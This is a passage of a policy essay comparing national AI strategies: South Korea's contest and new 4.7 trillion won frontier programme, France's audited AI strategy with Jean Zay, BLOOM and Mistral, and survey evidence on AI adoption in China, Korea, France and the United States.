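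Six weeks of confusion followed. Press reports suggested that the ministry might cancel the third evaluation and set up a special purpose company, a firm created for a single project, to build a top-tier model. On September 29 Bae wrote on Facebook that the contest would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. The ministry's explanation was that the world had changed. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes a response from Han Dong-hoon, a lawmaker, who wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

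Ryu described the new plan to reporters on October 2. A separate frontier programme would start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of public money, more than twenty times what the contest had cost by the end of its first year. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion won would go to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

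According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the September budget proposal allots 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, and its data budget should pay for about 1 trillion tokens. The GPU money comes to 385 million won, or some $285,000, per GPU, so it presumably covers servers, networks and running costs too. The data would cost about $590 per million tokens. At that price the ministry must be paying for specially prepared material, because developers can collect ordinary web text for almost nothing. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly fifteen times as many tokens, most of them much cheaper.

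The form of state support also changes. In the contest, the state gives companies the use of chips and data, while in the frontier programme it will buy shares and companies must bring in matching private investment. Ryu presented equity as a way to share any returns with the public. Bae gave a second reason at a parliamentary audit on October 23, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The ministry had first intended to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. But they had competed for about 1,000 GPUs each, and giving them 10,000 or more would have looked like favouritism. So the ministry decided to hold a new open call and to invest instead of making grants.

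### Why the target is now Chinese

In an interview published as *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with American companies and their enormous capital. He thought Korea could get close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from private investors. He said a model of that standard would solve a great many of the country's problems.

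This is a large retreat from 95% of the world's best, although the government has not described it as one. It is probably a better target, because Chinese laboratories got within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of their American rivals' computing power, which makes them a more useful guide than OpenAI to what a follower can do. Korea also has legal access to Nvidia's newest chips, which the Chinese companies lack. If American export rules slow Chinese releases in 2027, the Korean target will rise more slowly too.

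The money may still be too little. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (around $15 billion) in its second funding round in 2026, more than four times Korea's public contribution. The plan depends on private contributions, which Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, put at 11 trillion won, for a total of 16 trillion ($11.9 billion). He asked whether companies would feel pressured to contribute, and whether a firm with that much capital would give whoever controlled it a monopoly.

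Park also asked who had decided on the programme. On October 6, five weeks after it entered the government's budget proposal, Bae answered that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. Some of the meetings had no written minutes because the project was still only an idea at the time.

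### The December budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Total spending is a record 825 trillion won, 13.3% above the original 2026 budget (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

The money for frontier AI comes through a new Future Response Fund, which was the main point of dispute in the budget. The fund spends extra tax revenue from the semiconductor industry on future growth and regional development (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The People Power Party wanted to use the revenue to repay government debt. Korea's chip makers are earning so much largely because the rest of the world is building AI data centres, so foreign AI companies are indirectly helping to pay for a Korean competitor.

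The two main parties agreed to cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. The cut came largely from moving eleven programmes, including child allowances and grants for marriage and childbirth, into other accounts, according to Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026), so it did little damage to them.

The AI budget seems to have passed unchanged. The day after the vote, the science ministry put its AI spending for 2027 at 9.4 trillion won, the same as in the September proposal. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, reports 4.6 trillion won for the GPUs, data and people needed to start work on a top-tier Korean model, and says the aim is still to become one of the top three AI powers. The difference between 4.6 and 4.7 trillion is probably due to rounding, since the September items for GPUs, data and talent add up to 4.675 trillion and people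 at the October audit were already calling it a 4.6 trillion won project.

The top-three goal has survived every change of plan, perhaps because it includes few measurable requirements. The United States and China are so far ahead that a country could come third without a frontier model, and Korean officials could already reasonably claim third place on some rankings. The much more demanding 95% goal lasted about a year.

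### Doubts about running two programmes

Bae argued for keeping both programmes because they do different jobs. Industry often needs cheap, fast, secure and specialised models, and a giant frontier model can be a poor fit. The frontier programme is for problems that smaller models can't handle. He gave the example of cybersecurity threats, which became a much more pressing concern for governments after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026.

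Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the division will last. He told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that if Korea succeeds in building a frontier model, companies and public bodies will probably use it, leaving little reason to continue with the other. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, worries about paying twice for things like datasets. He also pointed out that the contest had started as an attempt to build a frontier model.

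Lee's objection seems right in the long run but less convincing for the next two years. The frontier programme may fail or arrive late, and until then the contest gives Korean companies a reason to keep training models and people. The overlap in chips is also small, since two finalists with 1,000 GPUs each would use a fifth as many as the frontier programme, and of an older type.

The ministry has moved the selection of the contest's two winners from the end of 2026 to February 2027. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that in the same month the ministry plans to choose who receives the frontier investment, after a call that was due to open once the budget had passed. The two winners may join the frontier programme or concentrate on models for particular industries. Accounts of Ryu's October briefing differ on what other support they will get. In one, the promise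 of 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027 still stands. In the other, he was still considering whether to support them in the same way. He wanted to respect what the companies had been led to expect without letting it distort who receives the larger frontier investment.

Companies outside the contest know even less. In mid-October, 유 (2026), in the column *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, criticized the ministry for announcing the money without saying how it would select companies or what they would gain by taking part. Ryu had not yet decided whether to allow foreign investors, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment before any of it is paid.

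Choi mainly asked the government to define what it wants the new model to do and by when, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. The ministry had no answer in October. Ryu said he was still asking experts what level of performance would convince the public that the money had been worth spending.

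## What did France's AI strategy produce?

France spent its AI strategy money mainly on research, training and computers, and unlike South Korea it set no target for model performance. It now has more than 4,000 AI researchers, a public supercomputer with far more applicants than it can serve, and Mistral, the strongest European-owned AI laboratory. But private investors and American companies' Paris laboratories contributed more to Mistral than the strategy did, and Mistral's best model is well behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

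### Three phases and what they cost

President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani led a review for the government. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research. The government announced a second phase in November 2021, to train more people and get companies using AI, but most of it began only in 2023. Macron launched the third phase at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its priorities are computing, talent, wider use and trustworthy AI.

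The most careful account of the strategy's funding is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. French officials set a budget, then commit money by signing contracts, then pay it out, often years later.

| Phase | State money first planned | Budget after changes | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | €1,527 million | – | €1,272 million | No reliable total |
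| 2023–2025 | About €1,500 million | €1,055 million | €830 million by June 2025 | €289 million by June 2025 |

By mid-2025, the state had paid out less than a fifth of what it had announced in 2021 for the second phase, partly because any decision above €15 million needs the prime minister's approval, which takes months. The largest item, a set of university centres called "IA Clusters", received its first money in November 2024, three years after the announcement. By then the government had cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five.

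The auditors call their figures for the first phase approximate because officials had so much trouble reconstructing the spending. Research received more than planned (€588 million against €445 million), while the economy received much less (€114 million against €390 million). The government planned to spend €128 million on university courses but spent nothing. Defence and security received €366 million, more than a quarter of the total, which the armed forces ministry managed separately.

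The government puts its total effort at more than €2.5 billion, while *L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), gives €2.4 billion. The auditors' figures probably explain both. Adding first-phase commitments of about €1.3 billion to the reduced second-phase budget of €1.1 billion gives €2.4 billion. Using the original first-phase budget instead of the commitments gives €2.58 billion. By June 2025, the state had committed only about €2.1 billion and had paid out less than that.

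The figure is much larger if one counts AI projects in health, cloud computing and other fields. By that count, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024 under France 2030, its general investment plan. As with China's output totals, the amount depends on what counts as AI.

The auditors list five costed measures for the third phase, totalling €335 million. Of this, €170 million was already in the government's cloud strategy and €40 million was left over from the second phase, so only €125 million was new. According to a parliamentary question by the deputy Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the government announced another €655 million in June 2026.

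### What the auditors found

The audit office first examined the strategy in April 2023, looking only at research. It concluded that the strategy had kept France from falling behind. The government had chosen four "3IA" institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, and built AI research around them and other university centres. But it funded the institutes for four years at a time, less than their German equivalents had, and officials had gradually stopped tracking results.

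The second audit, in November 2025, covered everything. These are the four parts of the second phase:

| Priority | Budget | Committed | Paid by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | €688 million | €525 million | €136 million |
| Generative AI and computing | €136 million | €109 million | €50 million |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | €221 million | €185 million | €95 million |
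| Adoption by companies | €10 million | €10 million | €7.5 million |

The auditors count generative AI among the successes. At the start of 2023 France had one company building generative models, and within months it had about ten. Officials reacted quickly to ChatGPT, and the national coordinator for AI met many of the founders before they had set up their companies or chosen France. That may have influenced where some of them settled.

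The money came too late to have created the companies. The government announced its main scheme for generative AI, worth €58 million, in June 2023, signed the first contracts a year later and had paid €9 million by mid-2025. Officials had also failed to anticipate the technology. They began designing a national AI research programme in late 2021 and consulted scientists widely, but did not make generative AI a priority. China's industry ministry had not prioritised it in 2017 either, but the French planners had less excuse because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020.

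The results were weaker in embedded AI, which runs inside a device such as a car or an aircraft instead of in a data centre. Choosing embedded AI made sense because France has large transport companies that need it. But French makers of chips and other hardware have struggled to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money. In 2021 the government aimed for 10–15% of the world market in embedded AI by 2025, the closest France came to an output target like China's. Valentin asked the government in July 2026 how much of that target France had achieved.

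By 2024 the government had changed its indicator for embedded AI to the total that French AI start-ups raise from investors, with the goal of ranking first in the European Union. It used the same indicator for generative AI. One big funding round for Mistral could therefore meet the goal for embedded AI even if no cars used French chips.

The auditors found that the state had done little to adapt schools, universities and professional training to AI. It had spent almost nothing on helping companies adopt the technology, and from 2023 it set aside no money specifically for AI in public services. About a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations were still largely unimplemented.

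The Health Data Hub, a public project that received about €80 million of the strategy's first-phase funding, stalled. It was meant to give researchers simpler access to the health records of everyone treated in France, partly to train AI systems. Officials put the first data on an American company's cloud in 2020, which set off a dispute about privacy and sovereignty. They promised to move to a European provider within two years but did not. In 2022 they dropped their request for permission to hold a copy of the main database.

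The Cour des comptes made ten recommendations. The first was to create a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025, with a proper staff and authority over the budget, because the coordinator had essentially one deputy. It also recommended more permanent academic posts, more state purchases from French AI companies, shared public and private investment in computing, and a "realistic" ambition in chips. Progress on the first recommendation was poor. The coordinator left in July 2025, and according to Valentin, an opposition politician, his successor did not arrive until March 2026.

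France's position in world rankings is a less reliable sign of success, although the auditors cite it as one. Its rise from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025 is as poor a guide to capability as Korea's nine-place fall in the IMD table.

### Jean Zay and BLOOM

The first phase's most useful purchase was probably Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that opened in 2019. Researchers who publish their work can use it for free, with help from a team of engineers. It was modest by world standards, with 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) against 200 for the American machine Summit. Upgrades brought it to 37 petaflops in 2022 and later to 126, and the second upgrade cost only €45 million. Researchers now request more than five times the computing time available.

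In 2022 the open project BigScience used the Jean Zay supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model as large as GPT-3. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and more than a thousand researchers joined it. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and worked in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it. The auditors judged that it performed as well as GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented in 2020. This implies that BLOOM was about two years behind the frontier.

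The auditors call BLOOM a scientific success that nobody turned into a product like ChatGPT. They blame weak management, too little money, and the lack of a group of companies to take it up. They are probably right, but BLOOM also had a technical problem that France's public computers could not solve.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. In March 2022, weeks after BLOOM's training began, researchers at DeepMind showed that a model learns most from a fixed amount of computing when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM's team had planned for about two. They added some text at the end, bringing the total to 366 billion tokens, but it was too late to change the model's size.

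By the DeepMind rule, the same computing should go to a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training BLOOM at its full size by that rule would have taken nearly ten times as much computing, or about three years on the 384 Nvidia A100 chips it used for almost four months. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already owned around 10,000 of these chips. No project was going to get that much time on a public machine that hundreds of research teams share, nor would that have been a sensible use of a research computer.

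France and the European Union are funding a new public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, which is due by the end of 2026. It will be far more powerful than Jean Zay, but its users will also have to share it.

### Mistral

BLOOM had a successor of a kind in Mistral, a private company. Arthur Mensch, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the LLaMA language models at Meta. At least three of the 18 authors listed on the paper about Mistral's first model had worked on BLOOM. The public project thus contributed people to a private lab, as in China, where two founders of leading labs had worked together on a state-backed project.

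The state also helped a little with money and computing. In June 2023, before Mistral had a product, the public investment bank Bpifrance joined its first funding round of €105 million, led by the American venture firm Lightspeed. Mistral trained its first model partly on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that the European Union co-finances. The French state's investment in Mistral came early enough to have contributed to its models, unlike the Chinese state fund's investment in DeepSeek. But Bpifrance was one of many investors, and American venture capital would very likely have filled the round without it.

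Mistral has since raised about €5.8 billion in total, including some debt, which is nearly three times what the state had committed to the whole strategy by mid-2025. Over half of it came from a €3 billion round in September 2026. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) identifies the fund as the European Commission's. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026).

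Public money was more visible in this round than in earlier ones. Four of the 23 investors that Mistral names are wholly or partly public: the Scaleup fund, Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius. As with DeepSeek, most of that support came after the company had proved itself.

Valentin complains that Mistral's main investors are not European, which undermines its image as a champion of French sovereignty. He has a point about the American venture firms, though the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the 2025 round. If France had insisted on European money in 2023, Mistral would probably have been smaller or based in California.

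State contracts came even later. The armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, when investors already valued the company at €11.7 billion. Two months earlier, the auditors had complained that the state made very little use of its purchasing power to support French AI companies and that its digital agency preferred to build its own tools. State demand can't explain Mistral's rise the way police and city contracts partly explain Megvii's.

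Mistral mostly sells control. Customers can run its models on their own servers, pay its engineers to adapt them, or rent computing from it. It counts more than 125 large companies as clients, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Mensch said in February 2026 that revenue was running at more than $400 million a year, about twenty times the rate a year earlier. China's MiniMax, whose models were nearer the frontier, had revenue of $79 million in 2025. European companies evidently pay for a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, even when its models are weaker.

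Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, and it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher, according to Downing (2026), *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The Mistral model's strongest results were in cybersecurity.

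Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4 fell from 38 to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French trade article. Large 4's score thus dropped from 66% of Opus's to 43%. Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost similar amounts. Their developers may have tuned them to public tests, or the new tests may be harder for weaker models.

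Mistral said at the launch that Large 4 significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the United States or Europe, but on the new index it only ties with Meta's Muse Spark Open. Downing ranks Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. That is hard to reconcile with the 47 that Korea's Motif scored in August, unless changes to the index had lowered scores by October.

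Frontier performance may matter less to Mistral's customers than the company's marketing suggests. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. For these businesses, the relevant comparison is with other models they can download and keep. Several of the best such models are Chinese, and a French bank or ministry may not want to use them.

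### The 109 billion euros

At the Paris summit Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the following years, about 45 times the cost of the strategy's first two phases. He presented it as France's equivalent, adjusted for population, of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project. Almost none of it is state spending. The Cour des comptes describes it as private investment, essentially for data centres and computing.

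The biggest pledge, of €30–50 billion, came from the United Arab Emirates. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised €20 billion, the cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion and Amazon €6 billion. Brookfield and the Emirates together account for 46–64% of the total. The French pledges were smaller, such as €3 billion from the telecoms group Iliad.

Foreign investors had good reasons to choose France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and exported a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. The largest project is a campus outside Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Running at full capacity all year, it would use about 12 terawatt-hours, or a seventh of those exports. The government helped by offering sites with quick connections to the grid. The government could not have paid for the buildings itself, and the auditors say it cannot pay for the computing that AI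 will need either.

Much less has been built than investors pledged. The partners in the campus, Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral and Nvidia, announced it in May 2025 and planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open in 2028. Even on schedule, the campus, which is the largest project, would have spent only a small part of its money by now. Investors can also shrink or delay such pledges without breaking a contract, and the state has few ways to make investors keep them.

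The data centres may do little for French frontier capability. A model that an American company trains near Paris is still American, and the rent goes to the data centres' owners in Abu Dhabi or Toronto. France would get construction work, tax revenue and perhaps easier access to chips. The campus is the important exception, because a share in it could give Mistral more computing power than any French public machine, depending on how much of the capacity the partners sell to others.

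### Was the real product researchers?

Defenders of the strategy can argue that it aimed from the start to develop researchers and succeeded. Inria, the national computer-science institute that coordinates the strategy's research, estimates that the four institutes brought together more than 500 researchers in four years, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. France ranks third in the world in the number of specialised AI researchers. The nine centres that followed the institutes trained 39,200 people in 2023 and aim to train 101,600 a year by 2030. Private companies contributed far more than the 20% co-funding the state required.

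The timing fits this argument poorly in Mistral's case. The institutes began operating only in 2021, and a French doctorate takes at least three years, so their first students finished around 2024. Mistral's founders had left university long before. They came from the country's elite schools, which had taught mathematics well for generations before France had an AI strategy. The free software library scikit-learn, France's best-known contribution to everyday machine learning, also predates the strategy. The strategy's second phase gave €8 million to support scikit-learn and similar tools.

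Foreign companies were more directly involved in training the founders. Facebook, now Meta, opened a research laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google set up AI research there around the time of Macron's announcement. Lample and Lacroix did their doctorates in Meta's laboratory, jointly with French universities. They and Mensch then learned to train very large models at American expense, as many founders of Chinese labs had done at Microsoft in Beijing. In 2022, French public laboratories could have offered them that experience only during the few months when BLOOM was using part of Jean Zay.

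The French state did pay for some of this through a different policy, the research tax credit. The credit refunds 30% of a company's research spending up to €100 million a year and 5% above that. It covers every industry, including foreign companies' French laboratories, and costs more than €7 billion a year. The AI strategy has committed about €280 million a year since 2023. If only 4% of the credit went to AI research, it would match that amount. This is one reason Michallet and Garnier want to keep the credit.

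The credit's effect is less clear. A government commission's 2021 evaluation found that the credit's expansion in 2008 had raised research in small companies, but found no clear effect in larger ones. Meta and Google are very large companies, and might have come to Paris for its mathematicians without the credit. The credit probably helped start-ups such as Mistral more than it helped the laboratories their founders came from.

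The case for crediting the strategy is therefore strongest for the years after 2024, when its graduates began looking for jobs. The auditors doubt that universities can keep them. The clusters' money pays mostly for temporary posts, companies offer much higher salaries, and attempts to attract researchers from abroad fell short. This is a serious problem for the universities, but it may matter less for French frontier capability if the companies hiring the graduates include Mistral.

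## Did the targets spread AI through the economy?

If government targets worked mainly by encouraging applications, people in China, South Korea and France should use AI more than Americans, whose government set no such target. The French and Koreans do, but France already had some of the highest use in the world before its government launched a plan to get companies using AI, and Korean use surged after American chatbots got better at Korean. Estimates for China are so far apart that it could be well behind or well ahead of the United States.

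### What China's 70% goal counts

Applications made up more than half of China's AI industry by sales in 2025, but sales don't measure how many people or firms use the products. The State Council published the main document of "AI Plus", the government's policy on AI use, on August 26, 2025, under the title *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*.

The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with built-in AI, such as phones and computers, and agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

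It is unclear what the 70% target is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian policy analysis, found no guidance on how to measure it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, interprets the target more broadly, as 70% adoption of new AI applications in general.

Whether China meets the goal could depend on how "penetration" is defined. A ministry official said that companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026. Chinese buyers take roughly 160 million phones and computers in half a year, so if "penetration" means the share of new devices sold, China may be close to 70% already. If it means the share of devices in use, reaching 70% of a stock of well over a billion would take at least four years at 200 million a year. If it means the share of companies that use agents,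 officials have published no starting point.

A follow-up plan for factories has a goal that officials can meet more easily, because they only have to choose companies. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets a target of selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

### The share of people using AI

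Microsoft publishes the only regular estimate of AI use that covers all four countries using the same method. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company starts with anonymised usage records from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for other operating systems and devices, internet access and population.

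| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

France now ranks fourth in the world for AI use. Korea climbed from 25th to 12th in a year, and the United States is 21st. The latest figures for France, Korea and the world come from 조 (2026), *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*, and the American figure comes from 凤凰网 (2026), *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*.

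Korean use was much higher in a Bank of Korea survey of workers. Of the 16,342 employed people surveyed in August and September 2026, 66.5% said they used generative AI for work, according to 송 (2026), in *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*. The article's figure for the United States is 43%.

The Bank of Korea's and Microsoft's figures for Korea can't both be right. About 70% of working-age Koreans have jobs. If two-thirds of them use AI at work, they make up about 47% of the working-age population, which is more than Microsoft's figure for that whole population. The same calculation for the United States gives about 31%, just under Microsoft's 33%. Microsoft may be missing Koreans who use AI mainly on phones or through local services, or the bank's respondents may be more interested in technology than most workers. Microsoft plans to add newer AI tools to its count, according to 오 (2026),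 in *챗GPT 유료 결제는 세계 2위인데…韓 AI 사용률은 왜 12위일까*.

Comparisons between separate surveys also depend on when each survey was done. In 2025 the Bank of Korea found that 51.8% of workers used AI at work, about twice the American rate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*. But HRM Asia's *Over half of South Korea’s workforce now uses GenAI* traces the American figure of 26.5% to a paper from late 2024. The Korean survey took place in May and June 2025, so part of the gap came from half a year of growth in AI use.

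### How many Chinese people use AI?

Microsoft's estimate for China is almost certainly far too low. It implies that about 160 million people of working age used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Yet ByteDance's Doubao alone had 172 million monthly users that September, according to QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that tracks app use.

The rest of Microsoft's Chinese data has the same problem. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, but QuestMobile counted fewer users for DeepSeek than for Doubao. Microsoft also found that Chinese use grew by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when Tencent and Alibaba gave away billions of yuan over the lunar new year holiday to attract people to their chatbots. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*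 (2026) passes on a warning that coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate more uncertain.

The official Chinese count is much higher. The China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys people by telephone, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, and 602 million in December, or 42.8%. The center is a state body, and its surveys rely on people recognising which of their apps are generative AI. Its figures include children and pensioners, so the share among working-age people is probably higher.

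The true Chinese rate is therefore probably closer to Korea's than to the 16% in Microsoft's table. But AI Plus can't have started the growth in use, because the center's count doubled between December 2024 and June 2025, before the State Council published the policy. DeepSeek's R1, which made chatbots a national craze, came out in January 2025.

### Use by companies

China's industry minister said in March 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua. He did not define "adopted", so a manufacturer with one AI camera that checks for scratches might count the same as one with a fully automated plant.

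Independent surveys of Chinese companies mostly come from firms that sell AI. IBM's 2022 survey of technology managers put AI adoption at 58% in China and 25% in the United States. In 2024 the software company SAS found that 83% of the Chinese organisations it surveyed used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. Such surveys greatly exaggerate how common AI is. A year after IBM's survey, the US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of American businesses used AI.

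The best official figures count different kinds of firm, so they can't settle which country is ahead.

| Country | Firms counted | Share using AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | Manufacturers with sales of at least 20 million yuan | Over 30% | No published definition of use; no small firms or services |
| South Korea | Small and medium-sized firms | 31% | Leaves out groups such as Samsung and Hyundai |
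| France, 2024 | Firms with at least ten employees | 10% | Leaves out the smallest firms; predates much of the growth |
| United States, late 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | 10% or 17% | Result depends on the question |

The two American figures differ because the Census Bureau changed its question. It first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. When it asked instead about any business function, which includes uses such as drafting emails, the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. The French figure is from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, which put the EU average at 13.5% that year. The Korean figure is from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea*, which calls Korean adoption low by international standards.

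In both France and Korea, personal use of AI is very high but use by companies is modest. Workers seem to have started using chatbots without waiting for their employers, which may be one reason why the economic gains are hard to find. The Bank of Korea reported in June 2026 that AI had cut working hours by 3.8%, but it found no correlation between the time workers saved and growth in output (Kim, *Bank of Korea report*). Workers may be using the saved time to take it easier rather than to produce more.

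### Ding's case that China spreads technology badly

Jeffrey Ding, who counted the provincial targets, argues that people overrate China because they look at its inventions and neglect how slowly its economy adopts them (*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, 2023).

The argument starts from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised their work around them. That takes decades and many ordinary engineers, so the country that trains those engineers can gain more than the country that makes the discovery. Ding's examples are the United States in the late nineteenth century, which trailed Europe in science but spread new machinery widely, and the Soviet Union after the Second World War, which invented a great deal but spread little of it.

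Ding regrouped the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, and found that China ranked more than 30 places lower for spreading technology than for inventing it. American companies were also about twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he reports that about 160 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against about 30 Chinese ones. This suggests that the United States can train AI engineers in many more places.

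Industrial robots are the usual counterexample. Chinese factories installed 295,000 in 2024, 54% of that year's global installations, according to the International Federation of Robotics. By the federation's count, China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, more than Germany or the United States but less than half of South Korea's 1,012.

The density figure is weaker evidence than it looks. China had about 1.76 million robots that year, so 470 per 10,000 manufacturing workers implies a workforce of only about 37 million. Chinese economic censuses count more than 100 million, which would lower the density to around 170, well below the American 295. Chinese robots are also concentrated in electronics and cars, while Ding's argument is about how far a technology spreads across industries.

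Consumer apps are a better counterexample because they spread quickly. The official count of generative AI users rose from 249 million to 602 million in about a year. Ding's theory concerns productivity, so he can reply that a popular chatbot does little for a textile mill. But the theory also assumes that a firm needs skilled engineers to apply a new technology, and this is less true of AI than it was in 2017. A company then usually had to collect its own data and train its own model. Now an office worker can type a request to a chatbot, and a small software firm can build on an open-weight model.

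The argument is therefore stronger for Chinese companies than for Chinese consumers. The SAS survey is consistent with this, since Chinese organisations were more likely than American ones to use generative AI but less likely to have fully implemented it (19% against 24%). Police camera purchases spread AI quickly through one part of the state, but the police had a budget and a single clear use for it, and most small manufacturers have neither.

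### Building models and using them

Of the four countries compared, the two with the weakest models use AI the most, by Microsoft's measure. The United States' best model scores highest on the Artificial Analysis index, followed by those of China, Korea and France. France has the highest AI use, followed by Korea, the United States and China. Microsoft concluded in *Global AI Adoption 2025* that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself produce wide use.

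The pattern is less clear if China's own count is roughly right, since China would then be about level with Korea. But even the corrected ranking doesn't fit the common view that America builds frontier models and China puts AI to work. Nor does it suggest that a country has to choose between the two.

A country's own AI laboratories may matter little to its AI users. Korea has the second-highest number of paying ChatGPT subscribers in the world, after the United States. The Korean government's model contest gave much weight to usability, but many Koreans were already paying for ChatGPT.

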